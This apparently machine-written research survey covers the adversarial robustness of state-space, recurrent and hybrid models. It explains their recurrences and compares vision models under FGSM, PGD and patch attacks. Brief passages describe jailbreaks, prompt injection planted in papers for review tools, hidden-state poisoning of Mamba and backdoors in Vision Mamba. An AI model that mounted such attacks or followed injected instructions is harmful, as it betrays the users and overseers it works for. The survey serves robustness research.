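# Adversarial and Jailbreak Robustness of State-Space, Recurrent and Hybrid Models

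## How the models process a sequence and what counts as an attack

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct outputs when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. Jailbreak robustness is a chat model's ability to keep refusing the requests its developers trained it to refuse, however a user words them. Most of what researchers know about either comes from convolutional networks, which slide small filters over an image, and from transformers, the design behind most large language models. Since the end of 2023, models that work differently have come into wide use. Mamba, a state-space model, and RWKV, a recurrent language model, take in a sequence one element at a time and carry forward a running summary of it. Hybrid models combine such layers with transformer layers. Few people have attacked these models systematically, and where they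 have found a difference from transformers, it is often unclear whether the architecture or the training caused it.

### Attention and the hidden state

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A transformer relates these tokens to one another through attention layers. *Transformers are SSMs* (Dao and Gu, 2024) defines attention as a computation that scores each pair of positions. The layer computes a query, key and value vector for each token. It scores the current token's query against the keys of all the tokens so far, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and outputs the weighted average of the values. With the vectors stacked into matrices Q, K and V, this is Y = softmax(QKᵀ)V. The formula itself does not penalise distance, so a token 50,000 positions back can count for as much as the last one.

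A transformer has to keep the keys and values of the whole text in memory while it generates, so its memory use grows with every token. *Jamba* (Lieber, Lenz and colleagues, 2024) reports that for a 256,000-token text, the keys and values take up 32 gigabytes in Mixtral, a transformer with about 13 billion active parameters, and 128 gigabytes in the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2.

A recurrent layer keeps a fixed-size array of numbers, the hidden state, and updates it with each token. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) defines a recurrent model as one that generates text with constant memory and in time proportional to the text's length. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) describes the trade-off between attention and recurrence in terms of compression. Attention does not compress the context, which makes it effective but computationally demanding,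 while a recurrent model is limited by how well its hidden state summarizes the context. If the hidden state loses a detail, the layer cannot go back to the text to recover it.

### The recurrence in Mamba

A state-space layer updates its hidden state and reads it out by two equations:

h_t = Ā_t h_{t-1} + B̄_t x_t

y_t = C_t h_t, with Ā_t = exp(Δ_t A)

Here x_t is the input at position t, h_{t-1} is the hidden state before the layer processes that input, and h_t is the state afterwards. The transition matrix Ā_t determines how much of the old state the layer keeps, the input matrix B̄_t determines how the new input enters the state, and the readout C_t determines which parts of the state reach the output y_t. The layer computes Ā_t from a matrix A, which is fixed after training, and a positive step size Δ_t. In Mamba, A is diagonal with negative entries, so every diagonal entry of Ā_t lies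 between 0 and 1 and the old state can only shrink. Each channel of the token's vector has its own state of N numbers, so a layer with D channels carries D × N numbers forward, however many tokens it has processed.

The name and the step size come from control theory, where the same equations describe a system that changes in continuous time and Δ is the interval between two observations. Gu and Dao give a formula for turning the continuous input matrix B into B̄_t. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mamba-3* that the released Mamba code uses the simpler product Δ_t B_t instead. The difference affects how strongly a new token enters the state, but not how old contents decay.

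Earlier state-space models used the same Δ, B and C at every position, so they processed every token the same way. Mamba computes all three from the current token, which Gu and Dao call selection. A stays fixed, but Ā_t varies with Δ_t. A large Δ_t erases most of the state and stores the current token, while a small one leaves the state nearly unchanged and adds little of the token to it. Gu and Dao tested selection on a task that requires remembering certain tokens scattered at random among filler. A plain network with the older fixed layer reached 18.3% accuracy, and the same network with a selective layer reached 97.0%.

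Selection also interests people who study attacks, because if the token sets the rate of forgetting, whoever writes the text has some influence over what the model forgets.

If the state is a single number, with A = −1 and Δ_t = 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2), then Ā_t = exp(−0.693) = 0.5, and each token halves the weight of the state's earlier contents. After six such tokens, that weight is 0.5⁶ = 1/64, or about 1.6%. With Δ_t = 0.01, the factor is 0.99 and six tokens leave 94%. With Δ_t = 3, a single token leaves 5%. In general, an input from position s reaches the state at position t multiplied by every transition factor in between, Ā_t Ā_{t-1} ⋯ Ā_{s+1}. The same products determine whether a small error in an early input fades or builds up. A real layer holds thousands of such numbers with different decay rates, so it has no single half-life.

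### Mamba-2, Mamba-3 and RWKV

Mamba-2, which Dao and Gu introduced in 2024, simplifies the transition by replacing the diagonal matrix with one scalar α_t times the identity. All the channels in a head, typically 64 or 128, therefore decay at the same rate for each token. Dao and Gu accept a slight loss of expressive power in exchange for a core computation two to eight times faster and room for a state at least eight times larger. The larger state makes an attack harder because there is more to overwrite, but the shared decay rate makes it easier because a single number controls how fast everything in a head fades.

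Mamba-3, from March 2026, adds a term for the previous token's input and lets the state rotate as well as shrink. Lahoti and colleagues report that these changes let the model solve simple state-tracking tasks, such as arithmetic on a running total, on which Mamba-2 does no better than guessing. Almost all the robustness evidence concerns the two earlier versions.

RWKV reached a similar design starting from attention. It keeps keys and values but adds them to a running total instead of storing them separately. The state was a vector in version 4. *Eagle and Finch* (Peng, Goldstein and colleagues, 2024) replaced it with a matrix S_t in versions 5 and 6. Each token adds the product v_tᵀk_t, which associates the value v_t with the key k_t, while the older contents decay at per-channel rates w. These rates are fixed after training in version 5 and depend on the tokens in version 6. Both versions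 also give the current token a learned extra weight when the layer reads the state.

This kind of decay cannot remove one item without affecting the rest. *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore builds on an older idea, the delta rule, in which the layer first subtracts what it has stored under a key and then writes the new value there. In its simplest form, the update is S_t = S_{t-1}(I − a k_tᵀk_t) + a v_tᵀk_t. When the key has length one and a = 1, the new value replaces the old one under that key, and values under unrelated (orthogonal) keys do not change.

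| Model | State update | Who or what sets the decay |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba | h_t = exp(Δ_t A) h_{t-1} + B̄_t x_t | the token, with a separate rate for each number in the state |
| Mamba-2 | h_t = α_t h_{t-1} + B̄_t x_t | the token, with one rate per head |
| RWKV-5 | S_t = S_{t-1} diag(w) + v_tᵀk_t | training, with one rate per channel |
| RWKV-6 | S_t = S_{t-1} diag(w_t) + v_tᵀk_t | the token, with one rate per channel |
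| RWKV-7 | S_t = S_{t-1}(diag(w_t) − κ̂_tᵀ(a_t ⊙ κ̂_t)) + v_tᵀk_t | the token, which also removes what is stored under the key κ̂_t |

(The sign ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, and a_t holds replacement rates between 0 and 1.)

These differences matter for any claim about "recurrent models" as a class. The input text cannot speed up the decay in RWKV-5, although new entries can still outweigh old ones. RWKV-7 keeps every decay factor above about 0.545, a limit that Peng and colleagues chose for stable training. Six tokens at the fastest permitted decay would still leave about 2.6% of the old contents, before counting what the removal term erases. Mamba's step size has no such limit, so its state can decay faster. An attack that forces rapid decay in Mamba may therefore need a different method in RWKV, and a result for one is weak evidence about the other.

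### Hybrid models

Hybrids keep a few attention layers so that the model can still look up exact details. Jamba, from AI21 Labs, is the standard example. Lieber and colleagues built it from four blocks, each with one attention layer and seven Mamba layers, so four of its 32 layers use attention. Its attention cache for a 256,000-token text takes up 4 gigabytes, an eighth of Mixtral's. Those four layers are enough for the model to find a single planted statement in a text of that length.

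Attention layers may give a hybrid a defence that a pure Mamba model lacks. An attention layer computes a token's key and value when that token arrives, and later text cannot change them. If a later passage overwrites the hidden state in the Mamba layers, the attention layers still hold the keys and values of the earlier tokens. Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) suggest in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* that attention may partly protect a hybrid in this way. They regard Jamba as an ideal test of whether the weakness of pure Mamba models carries over to hybrids, because seven-eighths of its layers are Mamba layers. Hybrids vary in both their type of recurrent layer and their share of attention. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano uses Mamba-2 layers, and Lahoti and colleagues list several other large hybrids built on Mamba-2 or on Gated DeltaNet, a relative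 of RWKV-7.

### Reading an image as a sequence

A model must turn an image into a sequence before a state-space layer can process it. *Vision Mamba* (Zhu, Liao et al., 2024) introduces Vim, which cuts a standard 224 × 224 pixel image into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. Vim adds a position embedding to each patch and scans the sequence both forwards and backwards, because a forward scan alone would give the first patch no information about the others.

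Flattening an image into a sequence separates neighbouring patches. In a grid 14 patches wide, the patch directly below another comes 14 steps later in the scan. With a decay of 0.5 per step, the upper patch would retain 1/16,384 of its original weight by then. In a 3 × 3 example from *2DMamba* (2024), the first patch decays eight times before a one-line scan reaches the last patch, compared with four times in a scan that runs along rows and then down columns. At 0.5 per step, the first patch would retain 1/256 of its weight in the one-line scan and 1/16 in the row-and-column scan.

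*VMamba* (2024) handles this problem by scanning the image along four routes, by rows and by columns, each in both directions, and then merging the results. A corner patch that comes first on one route therefore comes last on another. But a patch still receives information about the others only through a compressed hidden state, whereas attention would compare them directly. Many other scan orders have followed, including local windows and space-filling curves, and *Can Graphs Help Vision SSMs See Better?* (2026) treats the choice as central to how well these models perform. Scan order may matter just as much to how the models fail, since it determines which patches an altered patch can influence, and how strongly.

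*MambaVision* (Hatamizadeh and Kautz, 2024) is a hybrid model with four stages, the first two of which use convolutions. In each of the last two, the first half of the layers are Mamba layers with a single forward scan and the second half are attention layers. A robustness score for MambaVision therefore reflects all three kinds of layer, so the score alone is weak evidence about the state-space part.

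### Attacks on image classifiers

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a model make a mistake. For images, the perturbation budget ε limits how much any one pixel can change. Pixel brightness usually runs from 0 to 255, so ε = 1/255 allows a shift of one level, which nobody would notice. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how the model's error changes with each pixel. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the weights or gradients, and must query the model repeatedly or craft the perturbation on a different model and hope it transfers to the target.

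The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), takes one gradient step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

J is the model's loss, a measure of its error on the image x with correct label y, and θ is the model's weights. FGSM changes every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. In one early test, a classifier mislabeled 89.4% of the attacked images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM favors speed over strength. A model that withstands it may still fail against a slower, stronger attack.

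Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual next test. It takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each one, and pulls the image back within the budget whenever a step exceeds it. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) credits the method to Madry and colleagues and adds that random starting points make it more effective against models trained to resist attack. In *Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification*, Du, Li and Xu (2024) ran five steps of half a brightness level each with a budget of one level. Without the projection, those steps could have moved a pixel by two and a half levels.

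AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020, is a standard set of four attacks, three that use gradients and one that only queries the model. It needs no manual tuning, and an image counts as safe only if all four attacks fail on it.

Robust accuracy is the share of images that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. If a model labels 820 of 1,000 clean images correctly and 300 of them after PGD, its robust accuracy is 30%. This figure is an upper bound, because a stronger attack with the same budget might find errors that PGD missed. A high score can therefore reflect a weak attack rather than a robust model, especially for an unfamiliar architecture, on which standard attacks may work less well.

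### Attacks on language models

Swapping a token in a text is a visible edit, unlike changing a pixel's brightness by one level. Attackers seldom need to hide the edit, so most attacks on language models have no limit like ε on the size of the change and are judged by their effect. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. The attacker is normally the user, who is trying to get around the developer's rules.

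In prompt injection, the user is more often the victim. The attacker hides instructions in material the model processes, such as a web page or a document, and the model follows them. Le Mercier and colleagues divide such an attack into a trigger, which draws the model away from its task, and a payload, which contains what the attacker wants done. They note that people have already planted injections in scientific papers, which automated literature-review tools then process. They study a different kind of attack, in which a short text overwrites much of the hidden state. This directly makes the model forget, whether or not it also follows any instructions.

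Researchers score attacks on language models by attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful. The judge may be a person, a list of telltale phrases or another language model, and the choice can change the measured rate considerably.

The attack success rate of a jailbreak is meaningful only if the model refuses harmful requests without the jailbreak. Language models learn to refuse in post-training, the stage after pretraining that teaches a model to follow instructions and to decline some of them. A base model, which has had only pretraining, continues whatever text it receives. Suppose a base model complies with 95 of 100 plain harmful requests, and with 96 when each is wrapped in a jailbreak. The attack success rate is 96%, but the attack added only one compliant answer. It is just as easy to mistake a weak base model for a safe one, since it may ramble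 instead of producing anything harmful and so have a low rate.

Lieber and colleagues released the first Jamba as a base model, with a notice that it had undergone no alignment or instruction tuning and had no moderation mechanisms. A jailbreak test comparing it with a transformer chat model would mostly show which of the two had learned to refuse. Its successors did go through post-training, as *Jamba-1.5* (2024) describes. But even chat models can differ in their safety training. To compare recurrent models with Llama-2's chat version, Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba and RWKV-5 on a public set of conversations, whereas Meta had put Llama-2 through dedicated safety training. A model tuned on conversations that contain few refusals will learn little besides being helpful, whatever its architecture.

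## Attacks on image classifiers built from state-space layers

Most measurements of the adversarial robustness of visual state-space models come from two 2024 studies, whose main conclusions differ. Du and colleagues concluded that VMamba is more robust than transformers, though its lead shrinks in larger models. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) found that the smaller VMamba models were more robust than Swin, a leading vision transformer, but that the largest was less robust. The main reason for the difference is the perturbation budget. Du and colleagues let the attack change each pixel by up to one brightness level out of 255, while Malik, Shamshad and colleagues allowed up to eight.

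### Attacks within one brightness level

Du and colleagues tested classifiers already trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They compared VMamba mainly with Swin, which computes attention inside small windows and shifts the windows from one layer to the next. Both models process the image in stages, on a progressively coarser grid, and they classify clean images about equally well at each of their three sizes, tiny (T), small (S) and base (B). Vim keeps one grid throughout, so the group compared it mainly with ViT and DeiT, which do the same. ViT is the original vision transformer, and DeiT has the same architecture but a different training recipe.

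The table gives the percentage of images that each model classified correctly. The last two columns come from a sample of 2,500 images, and the others from the full ImageNet validation set.

| Model | Clean | FGSM, 1/255 | Five-step PGD, 1/255 | One patch altered | Four patches altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | 81.2 | 33.8 | 7.3 | 40.3 | 2.2 |
| VMamba-T | 82.2 | 48.6 | 28.3 | 50.7 | 11.5 |
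| Swin-S | 83.2 | 45.9 | 18.3 | 52.6 | 6.0 |
| VMamba-S | 83.5 | 53.4 | 34.5 | 59.9 | 13.7 |
| Swin-B | 83.5 | 49.8 | 21.6 | 43.7 | 2.2 |
| VMamba-B | 83.2 | 53.9 | 33.8 | 59.7 | 10.2 |
| DeiT-S | 79.8 | 40.5 | 16.4 | 6.6 | 0.0 |
| Vim-S | 80.5 | 53.4 | 36.1 | 63.5 | 21.0 |

Under PGD, VMamba leads Swin by 21.0 percentage points at the tiny size, 16.2 at the small size and 12.2 at the base size. Swin improves steadily with size, but VMamba-B does slightly worse than VMamba-S. Vim-S leads DeiT-S by 19.7 points.

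The patch attack, Patch-Fool, can change the pixels of one to four patches by any amount but must leave the rest of the image alone. Each patch covers about 0.5% of the image. The patches were picked at random, and the attack refined its changes over 250 steps. Altering one patch reduced accuracy to 6.6% for DeiT-S, 52.6% for Swin-S and 59.9% for VMamba-S. With four altered patches, no VMamba model scored above 13.7%. Under this attack, VMamba's lead over Swin does not shrink steadily with model size. With one altered patch, it is 10.4 points at the tiny size, 7.3 at the small size and 16.0 at the base size.

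These patch results need some caution. Patch-Fool was designed to expose weaknesses in vision transformers, so an attack designed around VMamba's scans might find more errors. The models may also have been tested on different samples. Vim-S classified 84.7% of its clean sample correctly, compared with 80.5% of the full validation set, and chance would rarely produce a gap that large in 2,500 images. The tiny Vim, by contrast, did worse on the sample than on the full set.

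Another version of Vim, fine-tuned on longer sequences, cuts a patch every 8 pixels instead of every 16, so the patches overlap and an image becomes 729 patches instead of 196. This version of Vim-S kept 41.4% under PGD, five points more than the ordinary one, but only 55.2% with one altered patch, eight points less. One possible reason for the drop is that an altered square of 16 × 16 pixels now falls at least partly within as many as nine patches. Both versions use the same kind of layer, so changing the patches and the fine-tuning can change how robust a model looks, and in which test.

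### Larger budgets

Malik and colleagues compared the second version of VMamba with Swin, ViT, the hybrid MambaVision and the convolutional networks ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt. They used 5,000 ImageNet images that are easy for these models. Nearly all the models classify about 97% of them correctly without an attack, so the robust accuracies are not directly comparable with those of Du and colleagues.

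At a perturbation budget of 8/255, FGSM left VMamba-T with 42.9% accuracy and Swin-T with 28.9%. The small versions of the two models had almost the same accuracy, and at the base size Swin was more accurate, with 54.8% to VMamba's 51.2%. PGD with the same budget, run for 20 steps of 2/255 each, reduced almost every model to near-zero accuracy. Those results are too close to rank the models, so the comparison at 8/255 rests on FGSM, the weaker attack.

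An appendix to the study gives results for PGD at 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255, so readers can connect the study with the earlier one.

| Model | FGSM, 8/255 | PGD, 1/255 | PGD, 2/255 | PGD, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | 28.9 | 12.6 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| VMamba-T | 42.9 | 24.0 | 5.2 | 0.3 |
| Swin-S | 48.0 | 25.9 | 6.7 | 0.4 |
| VMamba-S | 48.4 | 32.5 | 10.9 | 0.8 |
| Swin-B | 54.8 | 30.1 | 9.8 | 0.7 |
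| VMamba-B | 51.2 | 33.1 | 9.9 | 0.4 |
| MambaVision-T | 46.2 | 18.4 | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| MambaVision-B | 52.7 | 28.8 | 6.4 | 0.7 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 36.4 | 20.2 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 30.5 | 29.7 | 2.0 | 0.1 |

At 1/255, VMamba leads Swin by 11.4 points at the tiny size, 6.6 at the small size and 3.0 at the base size. The pattern matches the earlier study, but each gap is about half as large or smaller. The two studies used different images and probably different versions of VMamba, and their PGD settings may have differed at this budget, so it is hard to say which difference matters most. At 2/255, the leads are 3.3, 4.2 and 0.1 points, in the same order. At 4/255, no model reaches 1% accuracy. VMamba-T classifies 14 of 5,000 images correctly, and Swin-T classifies none.

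The rest of the table weakens the case that the state-space layers themselves provide the robustness. ResNet-50, a convolutional network from 2015, keeps 29.7% at 1/255, more than VMamba-T. Malik and colleagues write that visual state-space models are more robust than ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin under this attack. At 1/255 that is true of VMamba but not of MambaVision, whose base model does worse than all three counterparts.

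### Gradient masking

VMamba-T keeps 42.9% accuracy under FGSM at 8/255 but almost none under PGD at the same budget. Both attacks permit the same perturbations, so the PGD result overrides the FGSM one, which only measures how often FGSM fails. Even at 1/255, PGD cuts the model's accuracy to 24.0%, which is more damage than FGSM does with eight times the budget.

FGSM fails so often because the gradient describes the loss only very close to the image. Suppose the loss rises for two brightness levels in the direction the gradient indicates, then falls. A single step of eight levels overshoots the peak and may land where the loss is no higher than at the start. PGD takes smaller steps and can reverse direction if it passes the peak.

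In this case the gradients are useful, but FGSM uses them badly. When the gradients themselves are poor, PGD can fail too. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) defines gradient masking as a reduction, intended or not, in how useful a model's gradients are to an attacker. The model looks robust because gradient-based attacks fail, but attacks that need no gradients often still succeed. *ADAPT to Robustify Prompt Tuning Vision Transformers* (2024) gives the usual causes: gradients that vanish or explode, depend on randomness, or are incorrect. For example, if a classifier is so confident that the computer rounds the probability of the correct class to exactly 1, the gradient of the usual training loss is zero and FGSM leaves the image unchanged, even though the classifier might mislabel a slightly different image.

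A training choice alone can cause masking. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) links inflated robustness to label smoothing, a common technique that sets the correct class's target probability slightly below 1. Two architectures trained with different amounts of smoothing could therefore score differently under attack for reasons unrelated to their layers.

Researchers use simple checks for gradient masking, several of which appear in *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020). An attack with many steps should do more damage than one with a single step, and an attack that uses the model's own gradients should do more damage than one transferred from another model. Accuracy should also approach zero as the perturbation budget grows. VMamba passes all three checks, which makes severe masking unlikely. Milder masking remains possible, since *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense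 of Security* (2022) describes a defence that passed the standard checks even though its apparent robustness came mainly from poor gradients.

Another result gives a more direct reason to doubt the five-step PGD scores. When Du and colleagues blocked the part of the gradient that runs through the step size Δ, the attack became stronger, and VMamba-B's accuracy fell from 33.8% to 23.2%, only 1.6 points above Swin-B's score under ordinary PGD. A better attack might lower Swin-B's score too, but the result shows that ordinary PGD was not the strongest attack available against VMamba-B. Both studies would have benefited from AutoAttack, which includes a gradient-free component.

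### Attacks crafted on another model

Transferred attacks show which models make similar mistakes. Du and colleagues used PGD to craft perturbations on one model and tested them on another. Perturbations from Swin-T lowered VMamba-T's accuracy from 82.2% to 73.9%, while those from the tiny DeiT lowered it only to 79.4%. Perturbations from VMamba-T lowered Swin-T's accuracy from 81.2% to 68.4%. These losses are small compared with those from white-box attacks.

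Vim showed the reverse pattern. Perturbations from the tiny DeiT lowered the tiny Vim's accuracy from 76.1% to 66.4%, while those from Swin-T lowered it only to 74.0%. The group attributes the resemblance between VMamba and Swin to their similar staged design. The results for Vim fit that explanation, because Vim and DeiT both keep a single grid. If the type of layer mattered most, the two state-space models would probably not resemble different transformers.

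Malik and colleagues found that attacks transfer best within a model family. When they used FGSM at 8/255 to craft adversarial images on VMamba-T and tested them on other models, accuracy was 66.3% for VMamba-S, 72.2% for Swin-T, 72.7% for ConvNeXt-T, 74.4% for MambaVision-T and 79.5% for ViT-T. The study used easier images, so the models started from higher clean accuracy.

Perturbations transferred much better when the group used a stronger attack, a 20-step version of FGSM with momentum, in which each step keeps part of the direction of the previous ones. Perturbations made on VMamba-T reduced accuracy to 26.0% on VMamba-S, 50.8% on ConvNeXt-T and 53.8% on Swin-T, but only to 76.4% on ViT-T.

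Perturbations crafted on the first version of VMamba-B transferred better to Swin-B, a transformer, than to the second version of VMamba-B. They left Swin-B with 43.4% accuracy and the second VMamba-B with 48.9%. The changes between the two VMamba versions mattered more for this attack than their shared use of state-space layers.

### Low and high frequencies

Malik and colleagues also restricted PGD to one end of the image's range of spatial frequencies. They used the discrete cosine transform, which expresses an image as a sum of wave patterns, and a filter that limited which frequencies the attack could change. Low frequencies correspond to broad, gradual shading and high frequencies to fine texture.

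Low-frequency attacks did little harm to VMamba. Even with a budget of 16/255, VMamba-T kept 91.2%. Swin-T kept 91.3% and ConvNeXt-T 89.5%, so this robustness is not specific to state-space layers. ViT was the exception, as the tiny model kept only 46.3% and the base model 77.3%. ViT is also the only one of these models that keeps a single grid, which suggests that the staged design of the others may matter more here than the choice between attention and recurrence. Vim, which combines a single grid with Mamba layers, would be a good test of that idea, but the study did not include it.

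High-frequency attacks were far more effective. At 1/255, VMamba-T kept 58.1% accuracy, ahead of Swin-T at 49.1% but behind ViT-T at 69.3% and ResNet-50 at 72.7%. At 8/255, VMamba-B kept 10.4%, Swin-B 9.3%, MambaVision-B 18.4% and ViT-B 26.2%. VMamba therefore keeps its small lead over Swin in this test, but its ranking against other models changes considerably. A model that resists broad changes in shading can easily be fooled by changes in fine texture, and vice versa, so a single robust accuracy figure doesn't show how well it resists each.

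### Later tests

Later work has tested visual state-space models without using gradients. Song, Go and Jung (2026), in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, attacked Vim-S and MambaVision-B alongside transformers and convolutional networks. Their attack makes natural-looking edits to a photograph by changing the background, the weather or the materials. A language model proposes edits, an image editor makes them, and the classifier's confidence scores guide the next round. The language model also rejects results that look implausible or alter the main object. The attacker is limited to 100 classifier queries per image.

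On a set of 1,000 images, the attack succeeded 90.9% of the time against Vim-S, 89.3% against Swin-B and 88.0% against DeiT-B, but only 77.9% against MambaVision-B. Vim-S was also fooled more often than both transformers in three of four earlier query-based attacks. This is a fairly poor result for Vim after its large lead over DeiT under PGD. It does not refute the earlier result, because Vim-S is smaller than the two transformers and natural edits have no budget like ε. But it does mean that Vim's lead under small pixel changes cannot be taken as a sign of general robustness.

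The same study's transfer results fit the pattern from 2024, with Vim sharing more weaknesses with the single-grid transformers DeiT and ViT than with MambaVision, which also contains Mamba layers. Images crafted on Vim-S with a diffusion-based attack fooled DeiT 63.4% of the time and ViT 62.7%, but Swin only 57.1% and MambaVision 52.7%.

Results on medical images are less favourable. In *Is Mamba Reliable for Medical Imaging?*, Latibari, Nazari and colleagues (2026) trained MedMamba, a classifier that combines convolutions with state-space layers, on ten sets of medical images. They attacked it with FGSM and with 20 steps of PGD, both at 1/255. On chest X-rays used to detect pneumonia, accuracy fell from 93.3% to 13.5% under FGSM and to 0% under PGD. On one set of organ images, it fell from 89.2% to 57.9% under FGSM and to 52.7% under PGD.

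The group used largely the same training recipe throughout, so the difference between 0% and 52.7% comes mostly from the data and the task. The study has no transformer baseline, so it cannot show whether MedMamba is better or worse than the alternatives. The results do show that robust accuracy measured on ImageNet is almost useless for predicting the robustness of a hospital's own classifier.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Volumetric Medical Segmentation Models* (2024) does compare all three architectures, in models that outline organs and tumours in three-dimensional medical scans. As Latibari and colleagues summarize the results, transformers were more robust than convolutional networks, and the Mamba-based models were the most vulnerable. Segmentation is a different task from classification, so both rankings may be correct, but anyone claiming that state-space layers make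 vision models robust has to explain why the order flips.

Other security research on these models studies different threats. *BadViM* (2025), for example, examines backdoors in Vision Mamba, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model and later activates with a chosen pattern. A model's resistance to small perturbations is little evidence that it is safe from backdoors.

### How much to credit to the architecture

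VMamba is more robust to PGD than a Swin model of the same size when the budget is one or two brightness levels (1/255 or 2/255), and the advantage is larger in small models. Two groups independently found this advantage at 1/255. At 2/255 it nearly vanishes for the base model, and at 4/255 neither architecture has meaningful robustness.

Even this modest advantage may not come from the state-space layers. Both groups tested ready-made models that differ in more than their layers. Malik and colleagues point out that their ViT-B was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger dataset than the others used, so its scores are a poor guide to the effect of attention alone. The smaller ViT models did not have this pretraining, so comparisons across sizes are also distorted.

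Du and colleagues' results show how much training can matter. ViT-S and DeiT-S have the same architecture but were trained differently. Under FGSM, accuracy was 27.2% for ViT-S and 40.5% for DeiT-S; under PGD, it was 9.3% and 16.4%. Training alone produced these gaps of 13.3 and 7.1 points, although part of each gap reflects DeiT-S's higher clean accuracy. In the same tests, VMamba-B led Swin-B by 4.1 and 12.2 points. Differences in training could plausibly explain a lead of that size, and ruling this out would require models trained alike.

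Training a model on attacked images has a much larger effect than any of these. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports that Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L, trained this way, kept 62.3% and 60.1% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. Every ordinarily trained model that Malik and colleagues tested at the same budget scored below 1%, even though the attack was weaker and the images were easier.

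## Which parts of a visual state-space model make it vulnerable

Experiments on single components give better evidence of which component an attack exploits than comparisons of whole models' scores, which cannot show this. In these experiments, researchers have restricted what an attacker learns about one part of the layer, disturbed the order in which the model reads an image, and removed the state-space component.

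### Gradients through A, B, C and Δ

A pixel affects a Mamba layer's output in several ways. It changes the input x_t, and through it B, C and Δ. The chain rule adds these contributions together in the gradient that PGD uses:

∇ₓJ = g_x + g_B + g_C + g_Δ

Here g_B, g_C and g_Δ are the parts of the gradient that run through B, C and Δ, and g_x is the rest. Du and colleagues removed one part at a time and ran PGD with what remained, leaving the model itself unchanged. If the model's accuracy under attack rises when a part is removed, the attack had been relying on that part.

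The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly. VMamba-B* is a second version of the base model.

| Model | Ordinary PGD | A blocked | B blocked | C blocked | Δ blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VMamba-T | 28.3 | 28.3 | 32.7 | 29.6 | 31.9 |
| VMamba-S | 34.5 | 34.5 | 45.6 | 34.2 | 27.8 |
| VMamba-B | 33.8 | 33.8 | 41.8 | 42.9 | 23.2 |
| VMamba-B* | 34.7 | 34.7 | 42.6 | 42.4 | 25.5 |

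Blocking B weakens the attack on all four models, by 4.4 to 11.1 points. Blocking C makes a large difference only for the two base models. Du and colleagues conclude that B and C account for most of the vulnerability, and that larger models are more exposed through them. This fairly describes how PGD succeeds, but it does not show that a model with fixed B and C would be safer. Even with B blocked, the attack cut VMamba-S's accuracy from 83.5% to 45.6%, and an attack with more steps might do the same damage in other ways. Du and colleagues suggest training methods to make the output less dependent on B and C, such as dropout and weight decay, but do not report testing them.

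Blocking A doesn't change the attack because A is fixed after training. No pixel can change it, so it contributes nothing to the sum above. Du and colleagues instead take the result to mean that PGD has trouble estimating A's gradient, which might make the model more stable under attack. But the result would be the same whether or not A contributes to robustness.

### Does Δ protect the model?

On the three larger models, blocking Δ makes the attack stronger by 6.7 to 10.6 points. These results fit better with the explanation that the gradient through Δ points the attack in a less effective direction. Du and colleagues instead interpret them as a defensive ability of Δ that appears at the small size and tends to grow with model size.

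If every pixel moves by a very small amount η in the direction that raises the loss, the loss rises by about η‖g‖₁, where g is the full gradient and ‖g‖₁ is the sum of its absolute values. No other step of that size can raise the loss more, so an attack that ignores part of the gradient should at best do equally well. It can do better only if the loss is sharply curved, which is also why FGSM fails at large budgets.

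Δ is a likely source of such curvature, because it sits inside an exponential and the layer multiplies the resulting factors along the scan. If a state has A = −1 and Δ stays the same for 14 patches in a row, 87% of the old contents survive at Δ = 0.01, but only 21% survive at Δ = 0.11. An attacker who extrapolated linearly from the slope at Δ = 0.01 would predict −35% at Δ = 0.11, which is impossible.

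If this is right, Δ's protection is mostly gradient masking, and a fair estimate of robustness should use the strongest attack available for each model. That gives at most 28.3% for VMamba-T, 27.8% for VMamba-S and 23.2% for VMamba-B. By these estimates, VMamba becomes less robust as it grows, and its lead over Swin, which was tested only with ordinary PGD, shrinks much faster with size than it does when both face that attack.

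Δ could still give some real protection. Selection lets a layer give an odd-looking patch a small Δ, which keeps most of the patch out of the hidden state. One test would be to classify the attacked image using the Δ values from the clean image. If accuracy fell, the changes in Δ had been helping. Du and colleagues altered only the gradients, so their experiment cannot settle this.

### Missing patches

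The scan itself might be a weak point. *Visual Attention Exploration in Vision-Based Mamba Models* (2025) points out that patch order matters much more in a Mamba model than in a transformer. A gap early in the sequence might therefore harm everything that comes later.

Du and colleagues tested this by blanking out either whole patches of 16 × 16 pixels or the same number of pixels scattered over the image, so that ten patches corresponded to 2,560 single pixels. Swin was much more robust than VMamba to missing patches at every model size, but VMamba was more robust to missing pixels. The group concludes that VMamba needs an unbroken scan.

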